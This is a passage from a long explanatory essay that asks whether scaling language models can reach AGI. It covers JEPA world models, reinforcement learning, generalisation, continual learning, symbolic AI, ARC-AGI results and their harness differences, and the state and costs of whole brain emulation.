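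LeCun's remedy is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It differs from a language model in what it predicts. A language model predicts the data itself by scoring every possible next token, which is feasible because there are only perhaps 100,000 of them. Video has far too many possible next frames to score one by one, since even a small frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. Developers can still train a model to produce the next frame, but it then has to devote capacity to details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

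A JEPA predicts a summary of the next frame instead. A network called the encoder turns what the system has seen so far into a short list of numbers, s<sub>x</sub>, known as an embedding. It does the same for what comes next, giving s<sub>y</sub>. A second network, the predictor P, tries to guess s<sub>y</sub> from s<sub>x</sub>, and training reduces the squared distance between the guess and the real thing:

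loss = ‖P(s<sub>x</sub>) − s<sub>y</sub>‖²

Suppose the embedding holds only a car's position and speed. If the predictor guesses (12, 2) and the encoder summarizes the next frame as (12, 3), the loss is 0² + 1² = 1. The leaves don't affect the loss because the encoder can omit whatever doesn't help prediction. But an encoder could also give every frame the same numbers, which would make its predictions perfect but useless, so developers have to add a safeguard, such as a penalty when the embeddings vary too little.

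A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, learned to move unfamiliar objects on command, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars and has no plans for revenue. It aims to build world models that predict the result of each action a system might take, eventually including actions as abstract as entering a new market. The robot's success at moving objects on a table is weak evidence that the method will extend that far.

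Language models can evidently develop a world model by learning to predict text, so the claim that they have none looks too strong. However, accurate predictions don't guarantee that the world model is a good one. In 2022 researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. A later study found that models that predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly had an internal map full of impossible routes.

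Models that generate video have a similar weakness. World Labs, which builds such systems, wrote that they capture "what a viewer would see, not what is", which is close to LeCun's complaint about predicting pixels. The alternatives are also immature. The head of another world-model company, Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. Improving them will take far more data, and companies are already paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they do housework.

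It is also unclear how much of this is necessary for AGI. The definition used here covers cognitive work, and a system that can't stack tins might still draft contracts as well as a skilled lawyer. LeCun's argument therefore depends on his stronger claim that planning of any kind requires a better model of cause and effect than a system can learn from text.

### Imitation instead of experience

Supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton is a critic of language models. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, not what would happen in the world, because it has no goal there. On this view, training on more text only makes the model better at imitating people.

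Sutton's remedy is reinforcement learning from the start. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described one of its main methods, temporal difference learning, in which a system keeps predicting how well things will go and moves each prediction towards the one that follows. A chess program might estimate its chance of winning at 70 per cent and, one move later, at 40 per cent. It can then lower its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end. Brains appear to use much the same method, through the chemical dopamine.

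David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026. His program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest specialised chess programs. In April 2026 he raised over a billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that intends to build superintelligence in the same way. It has no product yet, and Transformer expects it won't have one for quite some time.

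AlphaZero shows that a system can surpass people without imitating them. But it could play millions of games quickly and cheaply, and the rules always determined who had won. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a hospital, and years of trial and error on real patients would be intolerable. Leading developers have adopted part of Sutton's remedy by rewarding language models for correct answers in programming and mathematics. Researchers still disagree about whether this can ever be enough when most of a model's knowledge comes from human text. Silver wants systems to gain their intelligence from experience, whereas developers of language models mainly use experience to improve abilities the models have already learned by imitation.

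### Too much data for each skill

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to show that scale works. He now calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says that the field is returning to research, "just with big computers". In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it. A second student, in his example, practises for only 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has not published a solution.

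In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Developers can train a system in almost any single skill with enough data, so on this definition a long list of skills does not make a system intelligent. To build systems that learn more efficiently, Chollet favors program synthesis, in which the system searches for a short program that fits the examples, with a neural network guiding the search.

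Driving is the usual example. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, while the driverless-taxi company Waymo has logged more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone come to about 6.7 million hours, more than 130,000 times the learner's requirement.

The comparison overstates how efficiently the learner learns, because the learner has already spent sixteen years looking at the world and moving through it, with a brain that evolution had prepared for the job. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggested to Transformer that people may just be better at learning what matters in the human world, which would be little help in predicting how a protein folds. Inefficiency also matters less when a developer can copy the result. One expensive training run can teach every car in a fleet, while each person has to learn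 separately. Poor generalisation is a much more serious obstacle where few examples exist, as in a new scientific field or the undocumented habits of a single firm.

### No learning after training

Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can use anything from earlier in a conversation, but it retains nothing afterwards unless another program saves notes and supplies them later. A new employee may know less than the model on her first day but be far more useful after six months, as she learns on the job. Patel made models' inability to learn this way his main argument for longer timelines in a 2025 essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind lists continuous learning among the unsolved problems.

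Continuing to train the model as it works, the obvious remedy, can cause what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters store many skills, so changing them to fit a new customer's paperwork can damage what the model knew about something else. Keeping a separate set of parameters for each customer would also be expensive, and a developer that tested a model for safety in March could not be sure that the tests still applied in June.

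People disagree about which kind of obstacle matters more. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader blamed the lack of continual learning on practicality and economics more than on any technical limit, and expected the big companies to pursue it harder if scaling began to falter. Another replied that no amount of reward training can turn a system that learned by imitation into a continual learner, because a continual learner has to learn that way from the start. If the second reader is right, developers would have to abandon much of what they have built, and this diagnosis would be the most damaging of the five for the scaling hypothesis.

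### No explicit symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit representations. For example, the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent works for any family, even one whose names are new to the program. A neural network must learn such patterns from examples and may apply them unreliably in unusual cases. But symbolic AI has a poor record by itself. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors to write hundreds of rules for diagnosing bacterial infections, and the resulting program lacked any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words.

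Several companies are now trying the combination, known as neurosymbolic AI. Yuan Cao, co-founder of Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes. He thinks language models alone can't produce truly new ideas, and would add a graph of concepts that the system can revise while it works. His company raised $13.5 million in March 2026. Its early demonstration was a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. However, two journalists at Transformer got something similar from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades.

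Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They observe that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, and attribute this to the rigorous abstractions that people had already built there. For other fields, they propose building such abstractions first, for example as knowledge graphs, which record facts as labelled links between things. They would then use the abstractions to generate exercises for training a small model in each field, with perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters. A coordinating model would split up each question and send the parts to these specialist models. Belova and colleagues think the specialists together could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model unnecessary.

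Another possible explanation for their observation is that mathematics and programming are also the fields where checkable answers make reward training easy. A field with clear right answers but no ready-made abstractions would help tell the two explanations apart, and unfamiliar video games come close to that.

A recently reported proof poses a problem for Cao's claim about new ideas. The commentator thezvi reported in *AI #196* in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A person was involved, and a proof can be new without containing any new concept. But if the report is right, critics who say language models only recombine what they have read would have to accept that recombination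 can achieve a great deal.

### What researchers expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of its community in which 76 per cent of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. People often quote this as three quarters of AI experts rejecting language models, and The Decoder ran a similar headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

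The question asked about scaling up all current approaches, so it was broader than the headline. It did not mention the incremental improvements that the scaling hypothesis allows. Someone who expected larger models and a few modest refinements to reach AGI could therefore reasonably have answered "unlikely", so the figure probably overstates support for the view that new ideas are needed.

The sample is also a reason for caution. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom about a fifth were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 260 (55 per cent) answered the questions on reasoning and about 150 (31 per cent) those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76 per cent presumably also describes a self-selected part of the sample. Academics may judge more independently than employees of companies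 that are raising money for data centres, but they see less of the newest systems. All the respondents answered before GPT-5 and later systems were released.

The same survey offers some support for the symbolic diagnosis. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 per cent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. "Half" is hard to interpret, however, because there is no unit for measuring how much of a system is symbolic.

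Hassabis gave a more recent and more precise estimate in a 2026 podcast interview quoted by Transformer. He saw a roughly 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. If not, he thought existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". This is one person's judgement, though an unusually well-informed one. Since he also expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, he presumably thinks any missing ideas will be found soon. OpenAI seems to be hedging as well, since it has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures.

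### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure the ability he thinks language models lack. In the first two versions, each task shows pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and a task usually gives only two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). One rule might make objects fall as if under gravity, and the next might delete everything except the largest shape, so memorising old tasks doesn't help much.

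ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games. A system gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The foundation that runs the tests also measures efficiency by tracking what each system spends and comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people need.

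Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the benchmark was released. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, passes on the model's action, and determines how much of its earlier work the model keeps between turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness works with any company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

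This memory made more difference than extra thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

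The two harnesses have led to misleading comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is true only on the adapter. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

Supporters of scaling can point out that a leading critic designed these tests around a supposed weakness of language models, and that a general-purpose language model overcame most of it within months. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not succeed by trying huge numbers of actions.

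Critics can reply that the first scores on each new version are the most informative, because developers have not yet had time to prepare for it, and that on ARC-AGI-3 those scores were close to zero. Once a test becomes famous, companies have good reason to train on similar puzzles. Such narrow training can produce a high score on the oldest version, ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant, a technology company, says that its model of only 75 million parameters, trained on nothing but ARC data for about four hours on one chip, solved about 76 per cent of the public tasks. That model is not generally intelligent, and it solved only about 17 per cent of the tasks on ARC-AGI-2.

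The results count heavily against the claim that language models cannot work out an unfamiliar rule from little evidence. Sutskever's complaint still holds in a weaker form, because Astra learned each game quickly but only after an enormous amount of training. The adapter results suggest that better memory can replace further training for a model with frozen parameters over the length of a game, though a game is much shorter than six months in a job.

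The evidence for the symbolic diagnosis is mixed. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus could take this as confirmation that reasoning needs symbols, but the model came up with the symbols itself, whereas Belova and colleagues would have people build them first. Astra also built a world model of each game, although a game with a few rules is much simpler than the physical world LeCun has in mind.

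### Could a new paradigm come soon anyway?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never be enough and asks how long the next advance as important as the transformer is likely to take.

His estimate rests on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which things that have lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. Suppose the last comparable advance came *a* years ago and the next will come *T* years from now. If today is a random moment in the gap between them, the fraction of the gap that has already passed, a/(a + T), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait *T* exceeds some number of years *t* exactly when this fraction is less than a/(a + t). So:

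P(T > t) = a/(a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so *a* is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years for the new paradigm is 9/12, or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that it arrives sooner. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, *a* is sixteen years, and the chance of arrival reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years. Many scaling supporters expect AGI to take about as long as these periods, so Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

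The rule is very sensitive to the choice of past event. The table applies it to five of the landmarks on Alexander's own list.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
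| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

Alexander has a reason for his choices. LeCun wants to keep deep learning and replace the language model, so the transformer is a fair match for the size of advance he has in mind, and Marcus wants something that goes further back. But for a sceptic who thinks the missing idea is as basic as the neural network itself, the same formula gives only an 8 per cent chance of finding it within five years. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of row, and that choice depends on how deep the problem goes, which is what people were already arguing about.

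The formula also assigns substantial probability to long waits. When *a* is nine, there is a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 81. Applied in 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1973. The next advance on Alexander's list came in 2010, and the formula would have given a wait that long about a 7 per cent chance. This shows how long a field can get stuck, though one bad miss does not refute a rule about probabilities.

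Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait, because the field now has far more researchers, and AI systems are beginning to help them. This is plausible, but the wait could also be longer, for two reasons. The next great advance may not be the one that AGI needs. If there is an even chance that it is, the chance of getting the needed advance within three years falls from 25 per cent to 12.5. An invention also takes time to develop, and five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those years scaling up and now have the computers ready. Those computers would help a new way of learning from text much more than they would help world models, which are short of suitable video.

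He also argues that companies will look seriously at other paradigms only when language models stop improving, and that they will then find one within a few months and continue to progress at the old rate. The first claim underrates the interest that other paradigms already attract, given the billion-dollar investments in AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. The second assumes that one of the existing ideas will work. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by 1971 and took decades to recover.

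A new paradigm could also come soon if language models invent it. Marblestone accepts that this could happen but doubts it will happen soon, because he thinks getting outside their own paradigm would be too hard for current models. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger position, that the models lack the creativity such an invention would take. If language models did invent it, scaling would have supplied the missing advance, and the new-ideas view as defined here would be false even though the first AGI had a new design.

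Alexander's reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that if AGI won't come from language models, it must be decades away. As a forecast, it depends too much on which row of the table is used to be very useful.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides expect losses to fall and benchmark scores to rise, so further gains of that kind will change few minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more to see whether their improvement extends to tasks unlike anything in training, causal questions, and long, multi-step problems. If performance there stays brittle despite the extra compute, the case for a new architecture gets stronger. They concede that nobody yet knows how to design tests that reliably distinguish real generalisation from interpolation between familiar examples.

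The history of ARC suggests paying most attention to models' first attempts at a new test. Testers could write new tasks after a model's training has finished, publish the harness in advance, and give the same tasks to people who have never seen them. If models begin to do about as well as people on the first day, it will be hard to maintain that they generalise poorly. If models again start near zero on every new kind of test, that will support Chollet and Sutskever's view, however quickly the scores rise afterwards.

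A test of continual learning would have to last longer. An employer could give a model and a new recruit the same unfamiliar job for six months and see whose mistakes became rarer with practice. Ordinary benchmarks barely measure this, and a model can improve on them while becoming less helpful. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. This is only one user's impression, which a six-month trial could check.

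Supporters of new ideas could also make a strong case more directly, by building a system that beats a language model with the same training compute at a broad range of cognitive work. Such a system might be based on joint embeddings or learn purely from experience. Beating the language model only at board games or at moving objects around a table would not be enough.

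## The case for copying the human brain

Whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain onto a computer, would not require researchers to find the ideas that language models may lack. Human brains already learn from experience, generalise from a few examples and go on learning for decades. A copy made with enough information about one brain should do the same, even if nobody had a theory of how intelligence works.

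Copying a brain may not require understanding how it works, but it does require knowing which details to include, and that is most of the difficulty. Neuroscientists know of many features that might affect a brain's behaviour, including its synapses, hundreds of signalling chemicals and the cells that surround the neurons. They don't yet know which of these a copy could leave out.

### The 2008 roadmap

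*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. If someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it could not.

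Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for simulating a human brain. The two coarsest treat the brain as a set of modules or connected regions, and the finest includes quantum effects. For the eight in between, they estimated the computation needed to run the simulation in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
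| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 7 | Also the amounts of proteins and the activity of genes | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8 | Also how proteins combine into complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10<sup>30</sup> |
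| 10 | Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The roadmap relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, the hope that at some level of the brain, a short summary can replace everything smaller. Engineers can similarly predict how far a bridge will sag without tracking its atoms. Most people at the workshop expected this level to be somewhere from level 4 to level 6, a range that leaves the required computation uncertain by a factor of ten million. The fastest supercomputers now perform somewhat more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so one might manage level 4, but level 6 would take millions of them.

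### Imaging and tracing

To map a brain's wiring, technicians usually preserve the tissue's structure with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes. The finished map of neurons and synapses is called a connectome.

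The images have to be extremely sharp because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from neurons, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers usually want each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, to measure 10 to 20 nanometres per side. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a mouse brain imaged at 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and a human brain more than two thousand times as much.

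Tracing has been a bigger obstacle than imaging. Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons, and a single mistake on a long axon can attach many synapses to the wrong cell. When researchers first imaged a whole adult fly brain in 2018, they needed an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct a neuron. The later FlyWire project cut proofreading to about 19 minutes per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, and *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts their proofreading time at 40 hours or more per neuron. At 40 hours each, proofreading the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million working years.

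In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons's account of the estimate, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, at least 95 per cent of the total. The whole project might take 17 years.

### Electron and expansion microscopy

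Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a more powerful microscope. Researchers fill the brain with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and the polymer swells and pulls everything apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate features much closer than 200 to 250 nanometres, but if the tissue has swollen sixteenfold, features that started about 15 nanometres apart can be told apart.

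The table compares electron microscopy with two expansion systems that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, one built for sharpness and the other for speed. The times show how long a single microscope would take to image a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres. The time for electron microscopy is based on the speed in Wellcome's plan.

| | Electron microscopy | Sharp expansion system | Fast expansion system |
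|---|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | Under 10 nm | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | About 250 nm across, 750 nm in depth |
| Time for a mouse brain | About 100 years | About 330 years | About a day per colour |
| Cost per microscope | $10–15 million, including its share of the imaging work | No figure available | $175,000–250,000 |
| Shows specific proteins | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The sharp system imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, so it is slower per machine than the electron microscopes in Wellcome's plan. The fast system's images are far too blurred to trace every neuron. So far, expansion microscopy offers high speed or synaptic detail, but not both. It could still be the better choice, because a laboratory could buy dozens of light microscopes for the cost of one share of Wellcome's imaging programme.

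Light microscopy can show which proteins are present, whereas electron microscopes produce grey images that reveal little about the type of each synapse. The research organisation E11 Bio uses this to make neurons easier to trace. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 distinguishable proteins into a mouse's brain, and each neuron produces some combination of them. Each protein can be present or absent, which gives 262,144 combinations, so software that loses track of an axon can often recognise it further on. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Using the method on a whole human brain would presumably mean giving the viruses to a living person first, which would be much harder to justify.

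### Have the costs fallen?

The estimates have fallen a great deal. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, though later in his essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He bases these estimates partly on expansion microscopy, barcodes, and PATHFINDER, a Google Research program that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

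Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million. Adding Wellcome's original imaging costs brings the total to about $290–560 million. Schons's higher figure is therefore plausible if PATHFINDER works as well across a whole brain as it has so far, but the lower figure of $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging.

Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at anything like these prices. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading rodent neurons at about $1,000 each, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain, which is well above Wellcome's estimate. The largest dense map of mouse tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons. Mapping a human connectome would take about a thousand times as much work as mapping a mouse's, and Schons extrapolates that the first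 human one would cost around $100 billion.

### Why the data run short

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how quickly a neuron recovers after firing. Even a simple model of a neuron contains hundreds of such settings. To get them right, researchers need recordings of living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than computing power.

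No experiment has recorded the individual spikes, or electrical pulses, of at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, but too slowly to catch individual spikes. Researchers usually modify neurons to glow when calcium enters them, then film the brain at 1 to 30 frames per second. Some fly neurons can fire more than 200 times a second, so their spikes blur together on film. Using newer indicators that respond to voltage, researchers have recorded some 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 frames per second, but in only one larval zebrafish.

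Larger brains are much harder to record because tissue scatters light. Microscopes can follow about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, but only near the surface. In people, surgeons have inserted probes that recorded up to about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

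Even a perfect recording of a brain may also not be enough. If two neurons always fire together just before a third, no one can tell from a recording which one caused the third to fire. An experimenter has to activate one without the other, for example with optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light. When researchers tested 23,433 pairs of worm neurons this way, signals often travelled differently than the wiring diagram suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

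Even a worm can require a lot of data. One group trained neural networks on recordings of 284 worms to predict the activity of worm neurons. The predictions held for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. If the group's scaling trend continued, reaching 180 steps would take recordings from more than 8,000 worms. This was a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and an emulation might need less data because the connectome rules out many possible connections between neurons. In a fly, only about 0.01 per cent of pairs of neurons share a synapse.

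Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, where researchers can collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual. Researchers could then learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and proteins, and apply this to larger brains that nobody can record completely. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia campus has started collecting such data from a larval zebrafish. The team recorded over 70,000 of its neurons for two hours during visual tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million, and the researchers expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

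Based on interviews and trends, Schons guesses that researchers with about $100 million could build an accurate and well-tested emulation of such a small brain within three to eight years. For mammals, the plan also requires the relation between structure and function to be similar enough across species, which nobody has shown.

### Computing power

Zanichelli and colleagues' website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. This assumes simple neurons, so the fair comparison is with level 4 of the roadmap, which requires a tenth as many operations per second. Such estimates are very rough. For a mouse, the website gives 5 to 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, while the full report gives about 10<sup>14</sup>.

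An emulation could easily need ten thousand times more computation than Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain, because it has to reproduce the brain's mechanisms even where a computer could get the same result with fewer operations.

Moving data between chips is currently a bigger problem than arithmetic. Schons estimates that a simple mouse model would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs) and a human one 20,000, and that the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The result shows that computers can handle a network with as many neurons as a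 human brain, but gives little evidence about whether such a network would think.

### The worm, the fly and the mouse

No existing model reproduces everything an animal does, even for the worm.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring diagram | What models reproduce | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, from several animals | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | Learning, neuropeptides, most other behaviour |
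| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Circuits for feeding and grooming | Learning, hunger and other internal states |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Responses of part of the visual cortex | The rest of the brain, and behaviour |

Critics of emulation often point out that nobody has emulated the worm C. elegans, even though researchers published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because its head swings from side to side and its body twists as it crawls. This explains the lack of data, but it also suggests that an animal with few neurons isn't necessarily easy to emulate.

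BAAIWorm (2024), one of the best worm models, simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and a body with 96 muscles. Its senses respond as the body moves, and it can crawl towards a chemical. Its developers compared five types of simulated neuron with direct electrical recordings. But they had to choose the synapses' properties by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity, so matching that activity is weak evidence that the values are right.

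The leading fly model relies much more on the wiring. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from FlyWire. They treated each neuron as a leaky integrator, whose voltage rises with excitatory input, drains away over time and triggers a spike if it reaches a threshold. When neuron *i* fires, its effect on neuron *j* is:

effect = sign<sub>i</sub> × n<sub>ij</sub> × W

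The sign is +1 if neuron *i* is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from *i* to *j*, and W is the strength of one synapse. Suppose W is 0.25 millivolts and a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. A spike through 12 synapses adds 3 millivolts. Three such spikes in quick succession make the neuron fire, but if they are spread over a longer time, the added voltage leaks away before the neuron reaches 7 millivolts.

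Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, W, choosing it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in one feeding neuron. The model's predictions were then correct in 91 per cent of 164 experimental tests. Adjusting a single number leaves little room to fit the answers by accident, so this is good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot about these circuits. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which are simple, well-studied responses. The model also leaves out learning and most effects of the chemicals that alter a fly's internal state, and its neurons stay silent until stimulated.

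Researchers have modelled only parts of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute for Brain Science built a model of a column of visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its firing rates and preferences for certain directions of movement resembled those of real mice, but a later study found that its electrical currents did not match until researchers changed the model's connections. Another group trained a neural network to predict how mouse neurons respond to unfamiliar videos. It predicts well, but it is a simulation because its connections do not copy the mouse's.

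### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body. A few days later, according to the brain emulation organisation Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

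Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) made a much more modest claim. The company had joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing virtual body and an existing model of the fly's visual system. The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Touching sugar, for instance, activates taste neurons in the brain model, and the activity of a few output neurons determines whether the fly turns, grooms or eats. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies, rather than the brain model, work out how to move the legs, and the team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects these controllers. The visual system hardly affects what the virtual fly does, and learning and changes in internal state, such as hunger, are largely missing.

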